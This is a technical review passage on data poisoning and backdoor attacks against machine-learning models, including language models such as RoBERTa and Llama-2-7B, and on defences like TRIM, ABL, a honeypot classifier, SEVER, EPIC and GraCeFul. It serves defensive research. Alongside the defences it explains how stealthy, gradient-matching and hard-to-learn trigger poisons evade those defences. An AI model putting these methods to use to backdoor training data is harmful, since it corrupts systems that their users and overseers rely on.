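In the 2018 tests of TRIM, which repeatedly refits a regression to the examples with the smallest residuals, the error stayed within 1% of its unpoisoned value. The attackers in those tests tried only to do as much damage as possible. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the attacker a second aim, which is to avoid detection. The attacker chooses poisons that maximise

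$$\lambda\, L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) - (1-\lambda)\,R,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on the poisoned data and $L_{\text{val}}$ is its mean squared error on clean validation data. $R$ measures the risk of detection, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage.

The obvious choice for $R$ is the poison's loss under a model fitted to clean data. That would draw the poisons onto the clean regression line, where they have little effect. The 2026 paper uses a product of two losses instead, one measured from a line slightly above the clean fit and the other from a line slightly below it. For a single poison with residual $r$ from the clean fit, the product is proportional to

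$$(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals. The risk is zero at $r = \pm\sigma$, so this term favours poisons that are about as far from the line as an ordinary clean example. Both terms also need rescaling, since otherwise one dominates and the poisons jump abruptly from obvious outliers to harmless points.

The attacker knows the training data and the type of model but not the defence, so the attack is not adaptive. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested it on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use, with contamination fractions of up to 45%. They compared linear models protected by TRIM, Huber regression or SEVER, the gradient-based filter, with an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data.

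Against the stealthiest attack, with $\lambda = 0.1$, most defences increased the test error. Even at $\lambda = 1$, some helped when fewer than about 15% of the examples were poisons but did harm above that. Huber regression performed poorly at several values of $\lambda$ on every dataset except the appliance dataset. In tests with small neural networks on the loan and heart-disease data, most defences again failed against stealthy poisons.

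The defences' settings may explain some of these failures. TRIM and SEVER rejected 40% of the examples regardless of the true contamination fraction, so when there were few poisons, most of the examples they rejected were clean. This can't explain failures near 40% contamination, where the setting was about right. In a synthetic example, TRIM also began to keep poisons at around 24% contamination, even though it was given their exact number. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poisons shift the fitted line until clean examples have the larger residuals, as happened with the noisy sensor.

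The proposed defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It keeps examples that are close to the prediction relative to this uncertainty. When poisons disagree with the clean pattern, the estimated noise grows and the band of accepted values widens. The defender does not have to guess the number of poisons, and the experiments used the same cut-offs for every dataset.

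BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there were few poisons, and better than most of them once the contamination fraction passed 20% to 30%. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on the Boston data. However, the tests used attacks that were not adapted to BayesClean. It still rejects examples by their residuals, so an attacker who could estimate the width of the band it accepts could try to keep the poisons inside that band.

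### Gradient matching

The attacks described so far lower a model's overall accuracy. Gradient matching, the method used in the otter experiment in *Witches' Brew*, instead changes the prediction for one chosen input, using poisons with correct labels. Other clean-label attacks perturb a whole dataset so that a network learns little of use from it.

The attacker looks for changes $\Delta$ to the training images that make ordinary training produce a network that mislabels the target. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Solving this two-level problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Geiping and colleagues approximate it.

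An attacker who could add any example would simply insert the otter photograph with the label "Labrador". Training on it would reduce the attacker's loss directly. Gradient matching tries to produce the same effect without the otter or the wrong label. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled otter would have, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients of the altered Labrador photographs. The attacker chooses the alterations to minimise

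$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. When the angle is small, a training step that lowers the loss on the Labradors also lowers the loss for calling the otter a Labrador.

The attacker computes both gradients for one network that has been trained on clean data. The victim's network starts from different random parameters, so the match is only approximate. In a test on CIFAR-10, however, the average gradient of the poisoned training data kept a positive cosine similarity with $g_t$ throughout training. With clean data, the similarity became negative after an early phase, so ordinary training then worked against the attacker.

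#### Why a loss filter finds little

The altered photographs have correct labels, so a network that has learned to recognise Labradors can usually fit them without memorising them. The cosine in $\mathcal{B}$ depends only on direction, so the poisons don't need large gradients either. They can therefore work with losses in the normal range.

As with the yellow square in the batch of ten, the clean data do little to counteract the poisons, because the otter photograph is not in the training set and the prediction for that one image can change without raising the loss on any other.

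Geiping and colleagues tested a filter that detects outliers in the network's internal features. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images. When the filter discarded 1,000 images, it removed 467 poisons, compared with the 400 expected from a random choice, and left more than three quarters of the poisons in place. The filter did not use losses, so the test supports the argument about loss filters only indirectly.

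Removing some of the poisons may not stop the attack. In five runs on ImageNet, the researchers randomly discarded half of the training data, both clean and poisoned, before training the victim's network, and the attack succeeded every time. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in three of five runs.

#### Success rates

The table gives the share of attempts in which a network trained from scratch assigned the target image to the attacker's class. The attackers prepared all these poisons with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network.

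| Dataset | Victim's network | Images altered | $\varepsilon$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 1% | 8 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

The three CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8$ come from a standard benchmark with 100 attempts, on which four earlier attacks never exceeded a 4% success rate. The ImageNet figure rests on only ten target images, with one trained network for each. It is still striking because the attack poisoned only about 640 photographs, or 0.05% of ImageNet, and took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

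The low figure for VGG11 shows that the attack depends on knowing roughly what network the victim uses. Geiping and colleagues removed much of this dependence by preparing poisons with six networks of three types, which raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. They also uploaded a copy of ImageNet poisoned with $\varepsilon = 32$ to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network they didn't know. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them.

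These results are for undefended training. Adversarial poisoning training, which simulates such poisons in every batch, was developed partly in response to them.

### What a loss limit costs the attacker

A limit on loss can still make an attack more expensive. To hold a model at the decoy parameters $\theta_d$, the poisons have to cancel the pull of the clean data. If $G$ is the largest gradient that any accepted example can have there, the balance condition gives

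$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_d)\|}{G}.$$

The left-hand side is the number of poisons per clean example. A filter that reduces $G$ by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the minimum number of poisons by ten.

For logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, an example with loss $\tau$ has a gradient of size $(1-e^{-\tau})\|x\|$. In the batch of ten, the common breeds have a loss of 0.11. If a poison's loss cannot exceed that, the factor $1-e^{-\tau}$ is at most 0.10, compared with 0.95 for the mislabelled dog. The attacker then needs about nine times as many poisons to produce the same total gradient, if the inputs are of similar size. As with the Huber loss, larger inputs can compensate, which is one reason to combine a loss filter with a limit on distance. With the hinge loss, the filter does not reduce the gradient, but it still limits where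 the attacker can place the poisons.

In experiments by Koh and colleagues, a combination of filters stopped or weakened attackers who had not planned for them. On MNIST-1-7, one poison per 100 clean examples raised the error to 4% without the slab filter but hardly at all with it. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past the defences. On Enron, a version of their slower attack without the clustering and other improvements never raised the error above 10%, whereas the full version raised it above 20%.

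Stealth also weakens poisoning attacks in regression. In experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues without any defence, the test error fell as the attacker gave more weight to avoiding detection. They argue that an attacker can compensate by poisoning more examples, which may be easy if the data come from thousands of identical sensors with the same security flaw. It is harder if each poison requires a separate account or break-in.

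The simplest poison for a targeted attack is a mislabelled copy of the target, but its loss would be high until the network memorised it, so a filter that ranks examples by loss early in training could catch it. Gradient matching avoids that risk, but its 90% success rate on CIFAR-10 required 500 altered images for a single target. When Geiping and colleagues divided 500 images among four targets, the success rate for each fell to 36%.

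## Treating a fast-falling loss as the warning sign

The backdoored photograph in the batch of ten has the lowest loss, 0.02, so a trimmed loss keeps it. A defender who knows that triggers are easy to learn could instead suspect the examples that the model fits first.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested this idea by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine backdoor attacks. With every attack, the average training loss fell faster on the backdoored images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs many more poisoned images. *DLP* (2024) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Early in training, a network was more accurate on poisoned images than on clean ones, for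 both a wrong-label and a clean-label attack.

Discarding the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work, because some backdoored images still have high losses at that point and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 backdoored images. Waiting longer does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low losses too.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) keeps the clean losses from falling too far, picks out a few images whose loss falls anyway, and uses those to erase the trigger. Training takes 100 epochs:

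1. For 20 epochs, replace each example's loss $\ell_i$ with $\text{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i$, where the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. Above the threshold, training works as usual. Below it, the sign flips and the optimiser pushes the loss back up.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
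4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on the other 99% of the data and raise it on the isolated 1%:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \text{mean loss on the 99\%} \;-\; \text{mean loss on the isolated 1\%}.$$

A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the training label a probability of 61%. In the batch of ten, the six common breeds and the backdoored photograph all have losses below the threshold, so step 1 pushes all seven losses back up. Li and colleagues say that backdoored examples escape the threshold because their loss falls so fast. The formula doesn't guarantee this, but the threshold worked in their tests. With BadNets at 10% poisoning, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were backdoored without the threshold, compared with 100% with it.

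Isolating 500 images still leaves about 4,500 backdoored ones in the training set. When Li and colleagues retrained a network from scratch without the isolated images, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Raising the loss on the isolated images instead reduced it to 3.04%. All the backdoored images share a trigger and a target class, so unlearning the connection between the two on a few images also weakens it on the rest.

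The weights in step 4 also help. Each term is a mean, so the 500 isolated images together count as much as the other 49,500, of which only 9% are backdoored. If the model fits all the backdoored images equally well, the push to unlearn the trigger is about eleven times as strong as the push to keep it.

#### Results for ten attacks

The table shows percentages for a small network on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 97.73% of the time on average, and clean accuracy averaged 83.55%.

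| Attack | Trigger | Attack success with ABL | Clean accuracy with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid | 3.04 | 86.11 |
| Trojan | Watermark | 3.81 | 87.46 |
| Blend | Random pixels blended into the image | 16.23 | 84.06 |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | 18.46 | 85.34 |
| SIG | Wave pattern, correct labels | 0.09 | 88.27 |
| CL | Grid and noise, correct labels | 0.00 | 89.03 |
| FC | Optimised to change internal features | 0.08 | 82.36 |
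| DFST | Image style | 5.33 | 79.78 |
| LBA | Optimised to change internal features | 0.06 | 80.52 |
| CBA | Mixture of ordinary image features | 29.81 | 84.66 |

On unpoisoned data, ABL lowered clean accuracy only from 89.12% to 88.41%. It did worst against the CBA, Dynamic and Blend attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's trigger is hard to isolate because it merges with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

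They also raised the poisoning rate to 50% and 70% while still isolating only 1% of the data.

| Attack | Attack success, 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned | Clean accuracy at 50%, without and with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 75.31 → 70.52 |
| Trojan | 3.81 | 16.11 | 29.29 | 70.44 → 68.56 |
| Blend | 16.23 | 27.28 | 62.28 | 69.49 → 64.19 |
| Dynamic | 18.46 | 25.74 | 69.36 | 66.15 → 61.32 |

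The weights may be one reason for the decline. At 50% poisoning, the push to unlearn the trigger is only about twice as strong as the push to keep it, and at 70% it is 1.4 times as strong. Few attackers could poison half a dataset, though, and a high poisoning rate makes isolation easier because the loss on backdoored images falls faster.

### A honeypot for language models

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) adapted ABL to fine-tuning language models in *Setting the Trap*, but it worked poorly. The attack success rate stayed between 67% and 91%. At best, 15.6% of the isolated examples were poisoned. After one epoch with the threshold at 0.5, the figure was 2.1%, below the 5% expected from random selection at the poisoning rate of their main experiments.

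Tang and colleagues explain that a pretrained language model already represents much of a sentence's meaning. It can therefore learn to classify sentences before it learns the trigger, whereas an image network trained from scratch has to learn everything at once.

But a trigger is still easy to learn from a model's lower layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the lower ones mostly represent words and phrases. Tang and colleagues froze RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained small classifiers on the output of each layer. The classifiers on the lowest layers quickly fitted the sentences with a trigger but did poorly on the clean ones.

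Their defence attaches one of these small classifiers, the honeypot, to the first layer and trains it alongside the main model:

1. Train the honeypot for one epoch with generalized cross-entropy, which gives more weight to well-fitted examples and so helps the honeypot learn the trigger.
2. Start training the main model. For each example $x$, compute the ratio

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{honeypot's loss on } x}{\text{main model's average loss over the last 100 steps}}.$$

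3. Ignore the example in the main model's training if $W(x)$ is below 0.1, and otherwise give it full weight.
4. Discard the honeypot when training ends.

Suppose the main model's recent average loss is 0.50. If the honeypot's loss is 0.02 on a sentence with a trigger, the ratio is 0.04 and the main model doesn't train on that sentence. If the honeypot's loss on a clean sentence is 0.60, the ratio is 1.2 and the sentence counts fully in training.

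Tang and colleagues tested the defence on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used four kinds of trigger: a meaningless word, an irrelevant sentence, a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. Without a defence, all four attacks succeeded every time. With the honeypot, the success rates on the base version of RoBERTa were, in that order, 6.56%, 7.71%, 20.87% and 22.90%. With the best earlier defence in the comparison, which limits how long and how closely the model fits the data, they were 16.35%, 52.15%, 60.52% and 59.11%.

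The word trigger's success rate stayed between 6.30% and 7.81% at poisoning rates from 2.5% to 12.5%. The model misclassified 6% to 7% of clean sentences anyway, so the trigger seems to have had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues write that the writing-style trigger's success rate stayed below 15%, but their table gives 23.95% at 7.5% poisoning and 28.70% at 12.5%.

The honeypot needs time to learn the trigger before the main model starts training. On SST-2, a warm-up of 200 steps left the word attack's success rate at 100%, while 400 steps reduced it to 8.64%. Lowering the cut-off for the ratio from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate to 34.57%, while a cut-off of 0.4 reduced clean accuracy from 93.71% to 83.54%.

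### Why 250 backdoored images fitted worse than clean ones

The results for ABL seem to contradict the trimming experiment by Shen and Sanghavi, in which a network fitted 250 backdoored CIFAR-10 images worse than clean ones early in training. Both experiments used 16-layer networks of the same family, trained on CIFAR-10.

The two findings are compatible if the backdoored images start with a higher loss than the clean ones and end with a lower one, like the backdoored photograph in the batch of ten. The important factor is then how early the two losses cross.

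The poisoning rate probably explains most of the difference. Li and colleagues poisoned 5,000 images in their main experiments, while Shen and Sanghavi poisoned 250. At 250 per epoch, a network needs 20 epochs to train on as many backdoored images as it would in one epoch at 5,000. Li and colleagues also tested BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on backdoored images fell faster at higher rates.

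ABL did work at 1% poisoning, only twice the rate in the trimming experiment. It reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.52% to 3.01%. However, ABL isolates images after 20 epochs, when the losses may already have crossed even at a low poisoning rate, whereas Shen and Sanghavi's filter depended on early stopping.

The triggers may also have differed in strength. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies trigger size, poisoning rate and model complexity as factors in how well a model learns a backdoor. Shen and Sanghavi used X and L shapes, and Li and colleagues used a grid for BadNets. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment covered only simple BadNets attacks. That can't fully explain the difference, because the loss also fell quickly for BadNets in their own tests. They trained without random crops and flips, which weaken backdoors, so their triggers may have been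 easier to learn.

An experiment could settle the question by varying the number of backdoored images from 50 to 5,000, using both the grid trigger and the X and L shapes, while keeping the network and training settings fixed. It would record every example's loss several times per epoch. If the losses cross later with fewer backdoored images for every trigger, the poisoning rate explains the conflict. If 250 images with the grid still reach a low loss within two epochs, the trigger or the training settings must be responsible. Repeating the test on pretrained models would show how much the starting point matters.

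Until someone runs that experiment, a defender who suspects a few hundred training examples are poisoned can't know whether to discard the examples with the highest losses or the lowest at a given epoch.

### Triggers that are slower to learn

Li and colleagues recognised that an attacker might keep the loss on backdoored images high, but they did not know how to do this without controlling the training procedure. They left the problem for later work, and attackers have since found several ways to solve it.

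One is to use few poisons with correct labels. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern, optimised to look to the network like a strong example of the target class. The researchers poisoned 25 bird photographs in CIFAR-10, or 0.05% of the dataset, and trained a network with ABL. Of the 500 images that ABL isolated, three were birds and none was poisoned. The attack still succeeded 98.47% of the time. With 250 poisons, ABL isolated only three of them, and the success rate was 100%. Step 4 then raised the loss on almost 500 clean images, and clean accuracy fell from 89.41% to 75.31%. The losses on these poisons were similar to those on clean images, so a filter that discards high losses would probably miss them too.

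A second way is to make the backdoor task harder. Most backdoor attacks use one target class for every image with the trigger, so the model only needs to recognise the trigger. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks whose target depends on the image's true class. For example, a cat with the trigger is classified as a truck, while a ship with the same trigger is classified as a bird. The model then has to recognise both the object and the trigger, which is not necessarily easier than the ordinary task.

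They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning and a white square as the trigger. ABL and the five other defences reduced the success rate of the single-target attack to about 12% or less. With several targets, none of the six worked reliably, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in half the tests. They attribute ABL's failure to its assumption that the model learns the backdoor faster than the ordinary task. A honeypot on the first layer might have a similar problem, since the lowest layers contain little information about the object.

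Harder triggers make the attack less successful when there are few poisons. At 0.2% poisoning and without any defence, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Wang and colleagues partly offset this drop by grouping similar classes and sending each group to a target class that looks very different, which raised success rates on CIFAR-10 by 6.7% on average.

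An attacker can also weaken the connection between the trigger and the label. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) does this by putting only part of the trigger in each poisoned training image and leaving half of these images with their correct labels. The attacker later uses the whole trigger.

Tang and colleagues adapted both techniques to text and tested them against the honeypot with a sentence trigger. The attack succeeded 18.31% of the time with correct labels mixed in and 10.23% with partial triggers. Combining the two with a lower poisoning rate gave 24.90%, compared with 91.22% without the defence. The honeypot therefore still blocked most attempts, but the original techniques targeted a different kind of defence. An attacker who optimised a trigger to be hard to learn from the first layer might do better.

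### How researchers test these defences

ABL is the most recent of the five defences that researchers most often use as baselines, according to the systematic review by Abad and colleagues. In their tests on CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and networks, clean accuracy with ABL was 79.9% without poisoning, 70.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 53.1% at 5% and 17.9% at 20%. Clean accuracy collapsed on the full ImageNet dataset, although it had stayed above 85% in ABL's original tests, which used a 12-class subset.

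Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. ABL's threshold and isolation rate came from datasets with 10 to 43 classes, so they may need adjusting for datasets with 100 or 1,000.

The review also found that most defence papers test wrong-label attacks with visible triggers, conditions that favour defences relying on fast learning. In their introduction, Abad and colleagues describe tests against adaptive attacks as almost non-existent, yet they count 58% of papers as considering an adaptive attacker. These claims are hard to reconcile, although considering an adaptive attacker may involve much less than building a strong attack.

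A single training run can also give an unreliable result. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times at 0.5% poisoning, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. The most common poisoning rates in the literature are 1% and 5%. Only about 5% of the papers test 0.5%, the rate at which Shen and Sanghavi found that the model fitted backdoored images worse than clean ones.

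## Filtering by gradients instead of losses

A poison's loss can be high, low or ordinary, so some defences examine its gradient instead. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, so it has a direction as well as a size. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) compares the size and direction of poisons' gradients with those of clean examples' gradients.

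Suppose a linear model with two parameters predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. If $r$ is the prediction minus the true output and the loss is $\tfrac12r^2$, the gradient for one example is $r\,x$. Eight clean examples are best fitted by $\theta=(1,1)$. An attacker adds two poisons with input $(0,4)$ and output $-0.5$, and ordinary training then gives $\theta=(1,0)$. At those parameters, the examples look like this:

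| Examples | Input | Output | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Two clean | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | (−1, 0) |
| Two clean | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.125 | (0, −0.5) |
| Two clean | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.125 | (0, −1.5) |
| Two poisons | (0, 4) | −0.5 | 0.125 | (0, 2) |

The poisons tie for the lowest loss. Trimming the two worst-fitting examples would discard clean ones and move $\theta_2$ to −0.09, even farther from 1. But the poisons have the largest gradients, which point in the same direction. The gradients vary most along the second axis. The two examples with the largest gradients along that axis are the poisons, and retraining without them gives $(1,1)$.

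The length of the gradient would have been enough to identify the poisons in two dimensions, but it often isn't with many features. In the earlier example with 100 features, trimming kept the cluster of poisons because typical clean points were even farther from the shifted mean. When a model estimates a mean, each gradient is the difference between the estimate and the data point. Along the line towards the poisons, the squared difference is 81 for a poison but about 2 for a typical clean point. The rest of the clean point's squared distance is spread over the other 99 dimensions.

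### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this idea into a filter that works with any ordinary training method:

1. Train a model on the current examples.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the mean gradient.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its centred gradient's component along $v$.
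5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

In the experiments, SEVER removes a fixed fraction of the data in each of two to four rounds. The version with a proof repeatedly removes every example whose score exceeds a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, and stops when the scores are small enough. On average, this removes at least as many poisons as clean examples.

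#### The guarantee

As in the attack with decoy parameters, poisons that hold the model at a point where the clean examples' mean gradient has length $c$ need an opposing mean gradient, of length $c(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The gap between the two groups adds

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,c^2$$

to the variance of the gradients in that direction. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, an attacker who wants to avoid a conspicuous spread must keep $c$ below a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. Either the poisons spread the gradients enough for SEVER to find them, or they can't move the model far.

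The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns parameters at which the clean gradient is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$, plus any error left by the training method. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters. The theorem requires limited gradient variance at every parameter setting the model might reach, and enough clean data for the average gradient to be close to the true one. For linear regression, the required sample size grows with the fifth power of the number of features and is far larger than the experiments used. Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that real data often have a few directions with naturally large variance, which their method does not exploit.

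If the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the model's loss is close to the best achievable. For a neural network, the guarantee is much weaker. A model with a perfect backdoor can satisfy this guarantee because its gradient on clean data is zero. Such a model can also satisfy the certified bounds for linear classifiers.

#### Drug data and spam

The regression test used 3,084 training records with 410 features to predict how strongly compounds affect a protein. The poisons pushed the model towards predicting zero for everything. Without poisons, the mean squared error was 1.23. Adding 10 poisons per 100 clean records raised it to 1.42 with SEVER and to between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, which included filters based on loss and on gradient length. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter, because they discarded mainly clean records.

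The spam test used the Enron emails and the attack from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. With one poisoned email per 100 clean ones, the highest test error under any version of the attack was 7.34% for SEVER and 13.43% to 20.48% for the other methods. Without poisoning, the test error was 3%.

With three poisons per 100 clean emails, SEVER's error rose to 13.53% under the worst attack. Under the hinge loss, some poisons had a gradient of zero and escaped the first round. After SEVER had removed other poisons, the retrained model misclassified the ones that had escaped, and they received high scores. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks that had caused trouble. In both tests, SEVER decided how many examples to remove using the true contamination fraction, which a real defender would not know.

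#### Attackers who plan for SEVER

Diakonikolas and colleagues tried many settings of their attacks and reported the ones that hurt SEVER most. On synthetic classification data, the worst of 56 settings at each contamination level raised the error from 5.8% to at most 9.05%. However, they did not optimise the poisons to keep the spread of the gradients small. The theorem covers an attacker who does, up to an unspecified constant. The stealthy regression poisons of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues evaded most of a group of defences that included SEVER, even though they limit only their residuals.

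Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how many poisons an attacker needs to cancel the clean gradient. In least-squares regression without limits on the inputs or outputs, any positive fraction is enough, because one example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. In logistic regression, no set of poisons can hold the model at chosen parameters $\theta$ if the number of poisons per clean example is below

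$$\frac{\theta^\top\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)}{0.28}.$$

If the numerator is 0.028, the attacker needs at least 10 poisons per 100 clean examples. Like a loss filter, a gradient filter can only increase this minimum.

### EPIC

SEVER needs a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network with about 11 million parameters, that matrix would have about 550 billion entries. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) uses a much smaller gradient, taken with respect to the input of the network's last layer. Its method, EPIC, defends mainly against targeted attacks whose poisoned examples are correctly labelled, such as gradient matching.

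#### Why only some poisons work

Yang and colleagues took 500 poisons made by gradient matching for CIFAR-10 and looked for the smallest subset on which the attack depended. For a network trained from scratch, that subset was 8% of the poisons, or 40 images. The attack succeeded with those alone and failed without them. When the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, the attack depended on about 90% of the poisons.

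Their explanation is that an attacker who may change each pixel only slightly can't give every image the desired gradient. The attacker can do this only for images near a point where the loss changes sharply, because a tiny alteration there has a large effect on the gradient. Matching the desired gradient is easier when only the last layer is trained, because the gradient then has far fewer dimensions.

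During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. Because the poisons start from different photographs, their gradients take different paths and also become isolated from one another. Yang and colleagues measured this separation after a few epochs, before the attack had succeeded. If the gradients all eventually matched the target's, they would be close together again, so a filter for isolated examples has to act early. SEVER instead relies on the poisons' gradients sharing a direction.

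#### The procedure and its results

EPIC first trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs. It then repeats these steps at regular intervals:

1. Compute the last-layer gradient of every remaining example.
2. In each class, choose examples, called medoids, that together represent the others as closely as possible. The number of medoids is 10% to 30% of the dataset.
3. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
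4. Permanently drop each medoid to which no other example was assigned.

The next table gives results against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, $\varepsilon=8$ and 200 epochs of training. Spectral signatures is an older filter that looks for unusual variation in the network's internal features.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
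| None | 45% | 94.95% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 3 h 22 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1 h 28 min |

EPIC's most accurate setting took 41% longer than undefended training, although Yang and colleagues write that the method needs almost no extra time. In shorter runs, adversarial poisoning training achieved a similar balance of protection and accuracy but took about six times as long. With $\varepsilon=16$ and 40 epochs, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence. EPIC reduced this to 10% with 10% medoids and to zero with 20% medoids.

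Bullseye Polytope is a targeted attack that alters images so that their internal features surround those of the target. EPIC cut its success rate from 86% to 1% when the victim retrained only the last layer, and from 80% to zero when the victim retrained every layer. Clean accuracy did not fall in either case. For networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 40% to zero in ten attempts, but clean accuracy fell from 61.80% to 57.50%. Training took about an hour with or without EPIC. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, count EPIC among the defences that prevent poisoning but reduce accuracy somewhat.

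EPIC was less successful against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack whose training images don't show the trigger. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.42% to 88.28%.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping the images with the highest loss, but this removed mostly clean images and left many effective poisons. Geiping and colleagues had not run this direct test of a loss filter in their original gradient-matching experiments. EPIC's theorem shows only that the training loss will fall much as it would on the full dataset, and it places no limit on the attacker's success.

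#### No test with clustered poisons

The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence but tests poisons made without EPIC in mind. To survive EPIC, effective poisons would have to form clusters. Yang and colleagues argue that making several poisons follow similar gradient paths throughout training would take too much computation. They leave the choice of suitable starting images to future work.

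EPIC drops a medoid only if no other example is assigned to it, so a poison may need only one close neighbour, not a large cluster, to survive. An attacker who can add images, not just alter existing ones, could submit each poison twice with slightly different noise. The two copies would probably have similar gradients, so EPIC would be unlikely to choose both as medoids. This would use up more of the attacker's budget, but if only 40 poisons matter, it would take only 40 extra images.

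### Fine-tuning data for language models

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) introduced GraCeFul, a gradient filter that runs before fine-tuning, when the model has not yet learned the trigger. The timing matters because a poisoned sample produces almost no gradient once the model fits it, like the backdoored photograph in the batch of ten.

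GraCeFul computes each example's gradient for only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. In the language model Llama-2-7B, this layer has 131 million parameters. GraCeFul then shortens the gradient in two steps. A cosine transform, the technique behind JPEG compression, separates slow from fast variation across the gradient matrix, and GraCeFul keeps the slowest 1/64. A second compression reduces these 2 million values to 32. Finally, GraCeFul divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one, even if the dataset is clean.

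Wu and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. With GraCeFul, they never succeeded, and clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its undefended value. On three of the datasets, the filter found at least 98% of the poisoned examples. On the fourth, WebQA, it missed 11% to 13% of them, or about 40, but the backdoor still failed.

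On one dataset of 5,000 examples, filtering took 40 minutes and training took 234 minutes. The total was 9% longer than the 252 minutes that training took without a defence. The method needs access to the model's parameters and a lot of memory to store the gradients.

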